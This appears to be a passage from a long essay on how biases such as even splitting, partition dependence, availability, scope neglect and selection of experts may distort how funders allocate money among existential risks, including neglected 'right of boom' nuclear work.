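Studies of companies suggest that professionals favour even splits too, but not necessarily by mistake. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, examine firms that take money from successful divisions to support weak ones. They attribute this to a general tendency to spread money evenly, whereas earlier researchers had blamed conflicts between headquarters and divisions. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* also finds fairly even budgets, but explains them as a way for top managers to communicate credibly with their divisions. A foundation might similarly keep funding a weak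 programme to reassure its staff.

The range of survival probabilities matters more than the participants or the pay. The tasks used baselines from 1% to 99%, a range in which the variable that people overlooked can be decisive. When every risk is small, as in the previous section's objection to the model, overlooking that variable makes almost no difference.

The tendency to spread money could still waste a substantial part of a budget. Suppose that three risks all have baselines near 97%, and that a dollar reduces them in the ratio 3:2:1. The Experiment 1 weights then predict a split of about 47/32/21. With linear returns, everything should go to the first risk, and the predicted split achieves only about 75% of the possible reduction. But if returns are logarithmic and 3:2:1 is the value of each doubling of spending, the best split is 50/33/17, and the predicted one is nearly right. This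 applies the weights well beyond the tasks they came from. Still, it suggests that spreading money, which was a mistake in the experiment because the instructions specified linear returns, may work fairly well where returns diminish.

The participants had exact figures, but a funder whose estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten has a better reason to stay closer to an even split, at least among options that have passed some test of merit. In finance, the theoretically best portfolio is extremely sensitive to errors in the expected returns, and an even split can be more robust because it doesn't use those estimates.

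### Even splits and the wording of the list

The tendency to split evenly is best known from pensions. *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans* (Benartzi and Thaler, 2001) studied American workers who choose how to invest their own retirement savings. Some used naive diversification, or what the paper calls the "1/n strategy", and divided their contributions equally among the n funds on offer. According to *Getting the Right Asset Allocation Mix*, published by Thaler's business school, Chicago Booth, savers' allocations depended greatly on the mix of funds offered. A saver who follows the 1/n strategy puts 50% in stocks when offered one stock fund and one bond fund. If the employer adds a second, nearly identical stock fund, she puts 67% in stocks, even though her attitude to risk hasn't changed.

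*Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans* (Huberman and Jiang, 2006), a later study of more than 570,000 participants in 639 plans, found that even splits were common, but that savers made them among the funds they had chosen, often a small part of the list. Huberman and Jiang point out that this could be rational. Funders who did the same with existential-risk work would also do much less harm than if they split their money evenly among all the options, provided they left out the poor ones.

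If people lean towards even splits, whoever draws up the list influences the result. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) call this partition dependence in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*. In one study, they asked Duke University students how the university should divide financial aid among families in different income brackets. The bracket boundaries were arbitrary but changed how much aid the students gave to the same families. In another study, the researchers grouped charities as national or international. Participants divided 100% between the two groups and then divided the national share among particular funds, so the grouping could influence them before they compared any charities.

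Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of the studies online with 607 Americans. She reports her results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Researchers commonly call a d of 0.8 large.

| Study | Original effect | Li's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Financial aid by income bracket | d = 3.54 | d = 2.12 |
| Charities by national or international group | d = 1.34 | d = 0.43 |
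| Choice of wines | Effect found, weaker among experts | Effect found, no difference for experts |

The charity study is the closest to grantmaking, and its effect shrank by two thirds. Its design may also have confused people. Leonardo Cohen, who reviewed the plan for PCI Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), doubted that most participants would realise the second 100% was only part of the first. Fox and colleagues had found that expertise in wine gave some protection, but Li found no sign of this protection. Cohen had questioned the measure of expertise, which counted bottles of wine, so neither result is much evidence about experienced grantmakers.

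Not every version of the effect is reliable. Zax, Bass and colleagues tested another of the original designs, in which people choose sweets from several bowls. They ran three experiments with 300 participants and found no clear evidence that the arrangement mattered.

The way a list groups the same risks could change how much of the budget each one gets. Someone who splits a budget evenly among AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change gives AI 25%. If the list divides AI into misalignment (systems that pursue goals nobody intended) and misuse (people who use AI to do harm), an even split across the five entries gives AI 40%. If the list also divides pandemics into natural and engineered, AI's share falls to 33%.

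Few people follow the 1/n rule completely, so these figures are upper limits. Suppose a funder thinks AI deserves 60% but moves only halfway from the even split to her own view. She then gives AI 42.5% with the four-item list and 50% with the five-item list. The five-item list happens to bring her closer to her own view. It would increase the error for a funder who thought AI deserved 10%.

The list may also affect the estimates themselves. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated an experiment on probability judgements with 603 participants. They found some support for partition dependence there too, though it varied with context more than they had expected. A funder who sees AI divided into several dangers might therefore give AI more lines in the budget and also judge an AI catastrophe more likely.

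### Donors who split their gifts

Experiments with charities come closer to real philanthropy. The economist Clair Null asked more than 200 donors to divide a gift between a charity they already supported and several international development charities. She varied the matching rate for each charity. If one charity receives $3 in matching money for every dollar donated and a similar charity receives $1, a donor who splits $100 evenly brings in $200 of matching money, while a donor who gives it all to the first brings in $300. Most of Null's donors gave to several development charities with similar missions even when the rates were unequal, and they lost matching funds worth 25% of their gifts. This result doesn't depend on hypothetical money or difficult probabilities.

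Null attributes two thirds of the splitting to "warm glow", the personal satisfaction of giving, which makes donors like variety. If so, many of them knowingly accepted a smaller total in order to support several causes. Other donors seem to be mistaken. *The many obstacles to effective giving* (Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow, 2020) lists splitting among the subjects that lay donors misunderstand in ways that make their giving less effective. Information could help these donors, but it would not change the minds of those who enjoy variety.

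Splitting can also improve a donor's choices. In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, Caviola and Greene (2023) asked people to choose between their favourite charity and one that experts considered highly effective. The 895 participants each had a hypothetical $100 (Harvard Magazine, *Making Charitable Giving More Competent*, 2023). When they had to give everything to one charity, 82% chose their favourite and 18% the effective one (Harvard Gazette, *Nudging donors toward more effective giving*, 2023). When they could also split the money evenly, 51% did, 46% gave only to their favourite and 3% gave only to the effective charity.

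The option to split therefore drew people away from both the most effective charity and their favourite. It still raised effective giving, because many more people had started with the favourite. These rounded shares imply that the average gift to the effective charity rose from $18 to about $29, while Caviola and Greene put the increase at 76%. A foundation that already gives everything to its best option would do less good by splitting its money evenly.

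### The worst-first heuristic

*The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) reports nine experiments with 3,653 participants, in which people focused too much on the biggest obstacle to success. This looks like the opposite of the error that Elga and colleagues found.

In a typical task, participants won a small bonus only if two independent requirements were both met. One might have a 20% chance of being met and the other 40%, giving an 8% chance of winning. Raising the weaker requirement from 20% to 25% or the stronger from 40% to 50% would increase the chance of winning to 10%. Participants could earn an improvement by typing "ab" a set number of times. In the first study, with 252 participants, they agreed to do so in 59% of decisions about the weaker requirement but 49% of equivalent decisions about the stronger one. Lewis and colleagues had expected the reverse, since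 the stronger requirement offered the larger gain in percentage points.

People still preferred to improve the weaker requirement in a second study, where improving the stronger one was the better choice. Of 67 managers who read about a self-driving car project that needed both sensors and navigation software, 87% chose to help whichever component was less likely to be ready. The descriptions gave the chances in words.

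The conflict with Elga and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because a person can give the worst risk the largest share and still give it too little. In the earlier example, disaster A got 41% when 83% was best.

But the two results disagree about options of equal value. Suppose three disasters have baseline survival chances of 10%, 20% and 30%, and spending the whole budget on one of them would add 20, 40 or 60 percentage points respectively. The ratio of gain to baseline is the same for all three, so an even split is best. The Experiment 1 weights predict a split of about 26/33/41, with the most money going to the disaster humanity is most likely to survive. Participants in the worst-first experiments leaned towards the disasters humanity was less likely to survive.

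Attention might explain the difference. The people Lewis and colleagues excluded for carelessness often preferred the larger gain in percentage points. Participants in the existential-risk task may have done the same, although they had passed a comprehension check and a catch trial. The format might matter too, because a weaker chance stands out more when people choose which of two chances to improve than when they divide a budget among three disasters. Lewis and colleagues also found that the preference for the weaker requirement shrank as the gap between the two improvements grew, and addressability varied widely in the budget tasks. Neither team gave both kinds of task to the same people, so the cause remains unclear.

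The disagreement matters because Elga and colleagues worry that people will neglect the risks humanity is least likely to survive, while Lewis and colleagues worry that policymakers will neglect less severe threats that are easier to reduce. The second worry is more relevant to funders who think all the risks are small. In that case, ignoring baseline survival does little harm, but a preference for the largest risk could draw money away from cheaper ways to save the same number of lives.

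### Comparing whole allocations

Elga and colleagues suggest that an adviser offer decision-makers several complete ways to divide the budget, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, rather than a list of projects with the risk reduction that each buys per dollar. Decision-makers could then compare the options without multiplying probabilities. In the example of disasters A, B and C, the funder would see an even split, a 41/34/25 split and an 83/17/0 split, which reduce the total risk by about 3.8, 4.2 and 5.6 percentage points respectively.

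Elga and colleagues did not test the proposal. The nearest evidence comes from Lewis and colleagues, who gave 840 people one of two versions of the same choice. Among those asked which requirement to improve, 64% chose the weaker one. The bias disappeared among those asked which of the two resulting lotteries to enter, as 50% chose the one with the weaker requirement improved. In another of their experiments, participants still chose one improvement at a time but could see its effect on the total chance of winning, and a bias of about five percentage points remained. A label alone may therefore be less useful than a choice between complete plans.

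This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The two lotteries were about equally good, so an even split in choices shows that people no longer favoured the weaker requirement, but not that they would recognise a better plan.

Under the proposal, somebody must also choose which plans to show, because a funder could read only a few of the 5,151 ways to divide a budget among three risks in whole percentages. If most of the plans shown gave AI a large share, the menu might influence the funder's choice, just as a finely divided list of causes can. An adviser who can calculate the labels can also calculate the best plan, so the funder's judgement is needed mainly for what the labels leave out, such as the value of learning or of lives saved in smaller disasters. The labels can be no more accurate than the estimates of probability and addressability behind them, which participants in these experiments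 never had to make.

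## Does attention follow the most vivid risk?

Real donors have to judge a disaster's probability for themselves, and memory can mislead them.

Suppose a donor wants to know how likely a type of disaster is. Counting past cases is slow or impossible, so she uses the availability heuristic and judges by how easily examples come to mind. This often works, because common events leave more examples in memory. It fails when an event is easy to recall for some reason other than frequency, such as heavy news coverage, a recent date or a film. The donor then overestimates the probability, ranks the cause too high and gives it too much money. There is much better evidence for the early steps in this account than for the last step, that she gives too much money.

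### Judged causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people how often various causes of death occur. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also overestimated some causes relative to others that were about equally common. Yudkowsky reports that participants thought accidents killed as many people as disease, though disease killed about 16 times as many. Participants also wrongly thought that homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer.

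People's exaggeration of particular causes of death is better evidence for availability than their general tendency to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Anyone who is unsure of the figures and guesses cautiously towards the middle will show this tendency, even if no cause is more vivid than another. But guessing towards the middle wouldn't lead people to give different estimates for two causes with the same death toll. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that these estimates differ because people hear about some causes more often, remember them better or imagine them more easily.

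In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared such errors with the deaths that two newspapers reported. The errors correlated with the papers' selective reporting at 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. *Charting Death*, a data project, quotes their finding that the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases together. Editors print what interests readers, so a fascination with murder could shape both the news and readers' guesses. The correlation therefore does not prove that newspapers cause the errors.

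News coverage of causes of death is still skewed. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from* compares American deaths in 2023 with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Homicide and drug overdoses get more coverage relative to the deaths they cause than cancer and heart disease do, according to FlowingData's summary, *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025). Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* describes a study by Calvin Isch of the University of Pennsylvania with a similar result for homicide, terrorism and chronic illness. The Our World in Data comparison confirms the skew but does not retest the link between coverage and belief.

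Knowing about the bias may not be enough to avoid it. Lichtenstein and colleagues told participants to avoid these distortions, but the participants could not. In a related experiment that Yudkowsky describes, 30% of participants were also very sure of a wrong answer, giving odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicides outnumber suicides. So a grantmaker's confidence about which risks are likely is weak evidence that she is right.

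### Disasters nobody remembers

Availability can also make people complacent. Yudkowsky notes that many people refuse flood insurance even when heavy subsidies make it a bargain. The geographer Robert Kates suggested in 1962 that people on flood plains struggle to imagine a flood that has never happened, and treat the worst recent flood as the upper limit. By stopping the frequent small floods, dams and levees can lead people to take fewer precautions, and the rare floods that get through then cause so much damage that the yearly average rises.

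By the same reasoning, people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened. But most people have seen the world end in films, and Yudkowsky himself complains that films supply many of the scenarios in discussions of existential risk. Availability could therefore make extinction seem too unlikely or too likely. A critic who blames availability for a funder's estimate needs to find out what the funder was remembering or imagining.

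### COVID-19 and the fatigue that followed

COVID-19 made pandemics vivid to almost everybody, but by the middle of 2023 people who worked on biological risk were describing a loss of interest. If money followed vividness, preparedness should have done well for years. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation and a former White House official, says in a report by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, that policymakers "are suffering from pandemic fatigue" and are tired of paying for preparedness. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes the same fatigue in government, and even less interest in "things that are bigger than COVID".

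Inglesby's remark resembles what Kates found on flood plains, where people planned for disasters no larger than the last one. Matheny's fits the availability explanation less well. The officials he describes could easily recall the pandemic, but they were sick of hearing about it, which made them less willing to spend.

These interviews are better evidence of mood than of budgets. The interviewees work in the field and want it to have more money, and Founders Pledge is making a case to donors. According to the report, fatigue also extended to many traditional philanthropic funders, and the field lost millions of dollars when charities linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The FTX money disappeared because a company failed, so a fall in total spending after 2022 would not by itself show that donors had lost interest.

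### How much should one event change a budget?

A funder who spends more on pandemics after a pandemic is not necessarily biased, because the event is evidence about how often pandemics happen. A simple model shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose that disasters of a certain kind happen at a constant but unknown yearly rate. A funder knows of 2 in the past 100 years. She can represent her uncertainty about the rate with a gamma distribution, whose mean is the number of events divided by the number of years, or 2%. If another disaster happens in the next year, she adds one event and one year:

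(2 + 1) ÷ (100 + 1) ≈ 3%

Her estimate has risen by about half, which supports a moderate increase in spending. In the earlier 60/30/10 split between pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, raising the weight for pandemics by half moves their share from 60% to about 69%. Tripling the estimate would take about four disasters in that one year.

The model also implies that the reaction should fade slowly. After three quiet years the estimate is still 2.9%, and it takes 49 quiet years to return to 2%. By this standard, a funder who raises spending by half after a disaster is right to do so, but cutting it back within three years is a mistake.

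A funder with less experience of a risk should react more strongly. If her 2% estimate had been a guess with only as much weight as ten years of records (0.2 events in 10 years), one disaster in the next year would raise it to 1.2 ÷ 11, or about 11%. A fivefold reaction to the first serious accident with a new technology could therefore be reasonable. An observer can't call a reaction excessive without knowing how firm the earlier estimate was.

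How much to spend on a risk also depends on more than its rate. A disaster can reveal that hospitals or governments cope worse than expected, which is a reason to spend more on the response. It can also attract other donors, whose money lowers the marginal return. A small donor might reasonably move money out of a cause just after a disaster draws others to it, and return when they leave.

### When bigger numbers barely register

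Even a funder with accurate probabilities may respond too weakly to the size of a catastrophe. The bird survey showed this scope neglect, and Yudkowsky gives other cases. Residents of four western American states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of their wilderness areas than to protect one. When researchers raised the stated risk of chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the amount people would pay rose fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

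In the water study, each tenfold increase in deaths raised the payment by about 65%. Suppose a donor valued all disasters that way. One disaster has a 10% chance of happening this century and would kill 10 million people. Another has a 0.5% chance and would kill 8 billion. The second causes 40 times as many deaths in expectation, but the donor would rate the first almost five times as important. She would give the second only about four times as much weight for its higher death toll, which isn't enough to offset its being 20 times less likely.

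The most widely accepted explanation is that people respond to a picture of one typical victim, such as a bird soaked in oil, which stays the same however many victims there are. Another is that people pay until they feel they have done their part. They may also have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" and give that figure whatever the question. A foundation could do something similar if it set the size of its pandemic programme before considering the scale of the possible disasters.

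The surveys probably overstate the problem for someone dividing a budget. A household that would pay $3.78 for a small reduction in risk may be unable to pay 600 times as much for a large one, while a foundation that has already set aside the money only has to compare uses for it. Each group in the bird survey also saw only one number, whereas a funder who compares two disasters side by side is more likely to notice that one is 800 times as large.

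### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

The resilience layer of defence exists to stop a catastrophe that kills most people from becoming one that kills everybody, so the difference between the two matters for choosing a stage. Schubert, Caviola and Faber studied how people judge this difference in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. People who ranked them in that order then said which step was worse, from nothing to 80% or from 80% to 100%. Schubert and colleagues counted those who chose the step to 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

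Their main studies had 1,251 British and 855 American participants, whom they assigned at random to five versions of the question.

| Version | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
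| Survivors go on to a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

Among Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 77% did in the version with a better future. Sterilisation made no statistically significant difference among the Americans.

A person who cares only about deaths should choose the step from nothing to 80%, because it involves four times as many deaths as the step from 80% to 100%. The low figures in the first row therefore do not show scope neglect. But the reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that many people had not thought about the future at all. The effect may be partly artificial, since the researchers told people what to consider and some may have guessed the expected answer.

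Even after the reminder, half of the British participants and three fifths of the Americans held the other view. They may care less about people who do not exist yet, or expect the future to go badly, neither of which is a bias. Telling participants to expect a better future had a large effect, which suggests that such expectations matter.

### Do estimates change priorities?

Correcting a donor's estimates will improve her giving only if she uses them. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) tested this with members of the public.

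People in their surveys rated extinction as fairly likely, with a median estimate for this century of 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants. When the researchers asked 185 Americans about extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In the first survey, the median American said that extinction would have to be 30% likely to deserve top priority.

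The researchers then tried to change these views. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a threat to everyone in a city of one million. The comparison made the scale of extinction more obvious, and the median probability at which people would make extinction the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%. Yet when they had to choose between reducing extinction risk and issues such as healthcare, their preferences shifted only from 0.54 to 0.64 on a scale from −3 to +3, a difference that was not statistically significant.

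In another experiment, some of the 568 American participants took 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying a disaster's probability by its size. Their median estimate of extinction risk was 5%, compared with 12% among those without training, but the two groups' priorities were almost identical.

Priorities were the same even when estimates differed by more than half. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be largely fixed. Participants may also have failed to apply the training to extinction, or may already have been reasoning the way it taught. Whatever the reason, correcting a vivid but mistaken probability might not change where donors like these give their money.

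Professional funders could be different. Some calculate a grant's value from explicit probabilities, so an inflated estimate would directly affect their decisions. But they also have more time, and colleagues who can challenge them. Almost all the evidence on availability and scope neglect comes from members of the public and students rather than people who make grants for a living. Researchers could test this directly by giving experienced grantmakers the same evidence about several risks, showing half of them a vivid account of one risk, and checking whether that half gave it more money.

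### The forecasting tournament

The best evidence about specialists concerns their forecasts. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Williams, who wrote about it with the institute, the participants were 80 experts on the various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another.

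According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, they gave 20% and 9%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were especially pessimistic about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

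The wording of a question can change estimates by far more than this sixfold gap. The institute also surveyed college graduates, mostly British and American. A commenter on the forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* reports that the graduates' median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one form of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. One form asked for a percentage and the other for odds, and they showed different example probabilities. The two estimates differ by a factor of 750,000, so neither can be taken as the public's real belief. The 5% in the American surveys above is therefore weak evidence against Yudkowsky's suggestion that people underestimate the risk of extinction.

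A member of the institute's staff, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it influenced tournament participants less, because experts had usually thought about the risks beforehand and superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but both groups also saw a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, most of them around 5%, which may have anchored some of the answers.

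By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the AI progress seen on four benchmarks (average) | 24.6% | 9.7% | Happened |
| Probability given to gold-medal AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | Happened |
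| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50/kg | $4.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, 2024 (million tonnes) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The Olympiad is one of the four AI benchmarks. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change. The accurate forecasters also didn't tend towards high or low estimates of existential risk. A funder therefore can't use the results to judge whether 6% or 1% is nearer the truth.

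### Who becomes an expert?

People who study a risk are often those who already worried about it. The commenter on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* notes that 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* reports a similar pattern for values among 71 people recruited through effective altruism and existential-risk groups, all of whom named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. In the basic version of the question, 24 of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad, compared with about a fifth of the public.

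Selection alone can create a large gap in forecasts. Suppose 1,000 people could work on a risk but haven't studied it yet. Six hundred of them put its probability at 1%, 250 at 5% and 150 at 20%. If 1% of the first group, 10% of the second and 30% of the third start working on the risk, the new field has 76 members. Their median estimate is 20%, compared with 1% for the original thousand, although nobody has learned anything or made an error since giving their estimates.

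Experts also know more, and someone who has spent years on a risk may have found dangers that a generalist would miss in a few weeks of reading. The tournament's AI questions support this, because experts gave much higher probabilities than superforecasters to the progress that followed. But on hydrogen and carbon capture, the experts were further from the truth. They expected more change in all of these cases and did better only where it came. That pattern fits selection as well as knowledge, and a handful of questions is too few to decide between them.

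Superforecasters were also selected, in their case for accuracy on short-range questions, where expecting little change is often a good strategy. The same habit could make them underestimate the chance of something unprecedented.

If experts' knowledge explained the gap, sharing it should have narrowed the gap. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, since nobody could prove a forecast for 2100 wrong any time soon. They point out that the people most worried about AI were extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones. But a person could expect slow progress at first and great danger later without contradiction. Some participants also complained that much of the four-month discussion was half-hearted. If they were right, it was a poor test of what experts could teach.

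A better test would follow people from before they study a risk until some years afterwards, including those who lose interest and leave. If their estimates rose as they learned, a funder would have reason to trust the experts' higher figures. If their estimates were high from the start and stayed there, most of the gap between experts and others would exist because people who already thought the risk was high had chosen to study it.

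## Why do some stages and approaches get little study?

A funder may judge every cause correctly and still spend money on the wrong kind of work. Researchers and charities decide which projects to propose, and they may avoid some stages and approaches for reasons largely unrelated to how much risk the work would reduce. Most of the evidence for these reasons comes from people's experience in the field, not from experiments.

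### Measurable problems and familiar skills

Researchers tend to make faster progress on problems they can measure. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue that concrete goals and metrics drive nearly all progress in machine learning. They consider a problem more tractable if researchers are improving on a benchmark (a standard test) for it. Preferring measurable problems is often sensible, because a benchmark exposes bad ideas quickly.

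A preference for measurable work becomes a bias when people assume that work they can't measure achieves nothing. Suppose one project demonstrably cuts a risk by 1%, while another cuts the same risk by 2% but nobody can demonstrate it. A funder who pays only for demonstrated results will choose the worse project. Many nuclear risk projects are like the second one. As Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* points out, the world has so little experience of nuclear war that nobody can check most theories about how one would escalate.

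A safety score can also mislead if it rises with general ability. Anomaly detection, for example, is an AI system's ability to notice inputs unlike those it has met before. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that image classifiers with higher general accuracy also tend to detect anomalies better. A safety researcher who raises the anomaly detection score just by making the classifier more accurate may have achieved little that other researchers wouldn't have achieved anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to report the effect on general ability beside the safety score.

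People also choose problems that suit their training. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect a problem to be neglected when it lies outside most researchers' skills or when colleagues don't consider it respectable. James Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Nuclear Policy Program, told Founders Pledge that American military planners do study how a nuclear war would unfold, but that their training taught them to win wars by overpowering an enemy, not necessarily to manage the psychology of escalation.

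Staying with a familiar subject can be the right choice. A biologist who would get ten times as much done on pandemics as on nuclear strategy should switch only if the next unit of nuclear work is worth more than ten times as much as the next unit of pandemic work. A funder has less reason to stay with familiar subjects, because she can hire people with other skills or pay to train them.

### Reducing a risk without removing it

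Some people want to remove a risk entirely, and lose interest in work that would only reduce it. Hendrycks and Mazeika find this attitude among AI researchers who try to design a completely safe system in theory. They object that people who run dangerous technologies know they can't eliminate risk, and that a search for perfection crowds out steady improvement. They acknowledge that abstract work can clarify goals and reveal future failures. Both are empirical researchers defending their own kind of research, and they don't count how many of their colleagues aim at zero risk.

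They prefer to count "nines of reliability". If p is the probability of avoiding failure, the number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Reliability can be measured in nines, where a 90% chance of avoiding failure is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. If a catastrophe has the same probability every year, an extra nine makes the expected wait for it ten times as long, for example 1,000 years instead of 100. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that returns to reliability don't diminish steeply.

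That conclusion depends on the danger recurring and the improvement lasting. If humanity faces a danger only once, raising the chance of surviving it from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9.

The wish to remove a risk entirely biases people against response and resilience in particular, because neither can stop a catastrophe from starting. Suppose a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons has a 1% chance of success, and a food programme that costs the same would certainly cut the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 5%. The campaign cuts that risk by at most 1% in expectation, so the food programme is at least five times as good by this measure, even though it leaves 95% of the risk in place.

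### Preparing for failure

Preparing for a catastrophe can look like giving up on preventing it. During the Cold War, many people ridiculed civil defence as futile against nuclear weapons. Others thought it dangerous because a government that believes it can survive or limit a nuclear war may be more willing to risk one, an effect economists call moral hazard.

The moral hazard objection has a break-even point, because the risk of extinction is the chance of a war times the chance that it then kills everybody. If preparation halves the chance that a war kills everybody, it raises the risk of extinction only if it more than doubles the chance of war. But if preparation cuts the chance that a war kills everybody by just 10%, a rise of about 11% in the chance of war cancels the benefit. The objection is therefore stronger against weak preparations than against effective ones. It is also stronger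 for people who care about wars that humanity would survive, because an extra limited war could kill millions.

Founders Pledge replies that wars can start by accident, whatever governments believe about their chances of surviving. It adds that civil defence might deter an attacker by making the effect of an attack harder to predict. These are reasons to think preparation is less likely to backfire, but there is little evidence on how large either effect is. Founders Pledge accepts that the worry is legitimate and argues that research on controlling escalation could help settle it.

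### Limiting a nuclear war

Nuclear specialists sometimes call the first use of a nuclear weapon "boom" and sort work by whether it takes effect before ("left of boom") or after ("right of boom"). Arms control and disarmament campaigns are mostly on the left. Work on the right covers the response and resilience stages, and includes keeping a small nuclear war from growing, ending it, and protecting or feeding the survivors. Deterrence and some other work belong on both sides.

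Founders Pledge argues that philanthropists neglect "right of boom" work, which aims to limit the harm after a nuclear weapon is used. Its researchers read the descriptions of nuclear grants in the Peace and Security Funding Index, a database of foundation giving, and added other grants they knew of. Although they counted doubtful cases as right of boom, this work received at most a thirtieth of the money, and Acton thought the true share was probably lower.

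The grants on Founders Pledge's list, from 2015 to 2022, add up to about $16.7 million. Rutgers University received almost half for research on the effects of nuclear war, mainly on the climate, and food research received about a quarter. Only two grants, of $400,000 and $135,000, have descriptions that mention escalation, and Founders Pledge marks the smaller one as unclear. The list is rough, since one $500,000 grant appears twice with the same details, but errors of that size wouldn't change the overall pattern.

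The total for nuclear work is also small. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Why we're entering a new nuclear age*, Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge said philanthropists would spend roughly $32 million a year on it after the MacArthur Foundation, the largest funder, left the field. A thirtieth of that is about $1 million. Ruhl compared this situation to a world of cars without seatbelts or airbags.

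Founders Pledge suggests that the imbalance could make a donation right of boom 30 times as effective as one to prevention, other things being equal. Under logarithmic returns, that is about right if doubling the spending on either side would do the same good. If doubling spending right of boom did only a tenth as much good as doubling it on prevention, the advantage would shrink to a factor of about three. Parts of Strategic Command, which plans for the use of American nuclear weapons, and of Homeland Security also work right of boom, but secrecy prevents outsiders from measuring how much they spend. Acton sees the government's work as a reason for outsiders to do more, because policy is easier to change on subjects that officials already think about.

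A commenter on the forum version of *Philanthropy to the right of boom* objects that past spending is the wrong measure of neglect. Once a nuclear war began, the commenter argues, governments would spend heavily on limiting and surviving it, but nobody would spend anything more on preventing it. A fair measure would therefore include possible future spending, weighted by its probability. The objection seems stronger for reorganising farming after a war, when a government might have months to act, than for stopping escalation, when it might have only minutes or hours. Any research on escalation that takes years would have to be done before the war, however much money became available once it began.

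Even a real gap may be justified. Founders Pledge looks for "undue" neglect, meaning neglect with causes unrelated to how much good a donation would do. It lists eight possible explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Would it make the neglect a mistake? |
|---|---|
| Funders have other moral aims, such as ending an injustice | No, they want something different |
| The work is politically unwelcome | Yes, unless the politics would make it fail |
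| The work would embarrass a foundation | Yes, unless the damage would harm its other grants |
| The work is too technical for some funders | Yes, if they could hire advisers |
| Funders think the work is futile | Only if they are wrong |
| Funders think the work is dangerous | Only if they are wrong |
| Researchers don't propose such projects | Partly, since funders could ask for them |
| Funders follow the government's interests | Yes, unless the government has good reasons |

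According to Acton, people on the left fear that admitting a nuclear war could stay limited would help to justify new low-yield weapons, and people on the right fear looking like Dr. Strangelove. The lack of proposals can also sustain itself, because researchers assume no one will fund such work and funders then see nothing worth funding.

Some areas may also get little study because funders lack staff time. Todd (2024) summarized more than 25 conversations with people in the field in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, and noted that funders linked to effective altruism gave almost nothing to nuclear security. When a reader asked why Open Philanthropy didn't do more, he replied that small grants in a new area take up time that its staff could use for larger grants elsewhere. He also leaned towards thinking that AI and the worst biological risks were more pressing.

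Founders Pledge interviewed nuclear experts but did not survey the foundations, so nobody knows how much each explanation contributes. There is fairly good evidence that the gap exists, but much weaker evidence that bias caused it.

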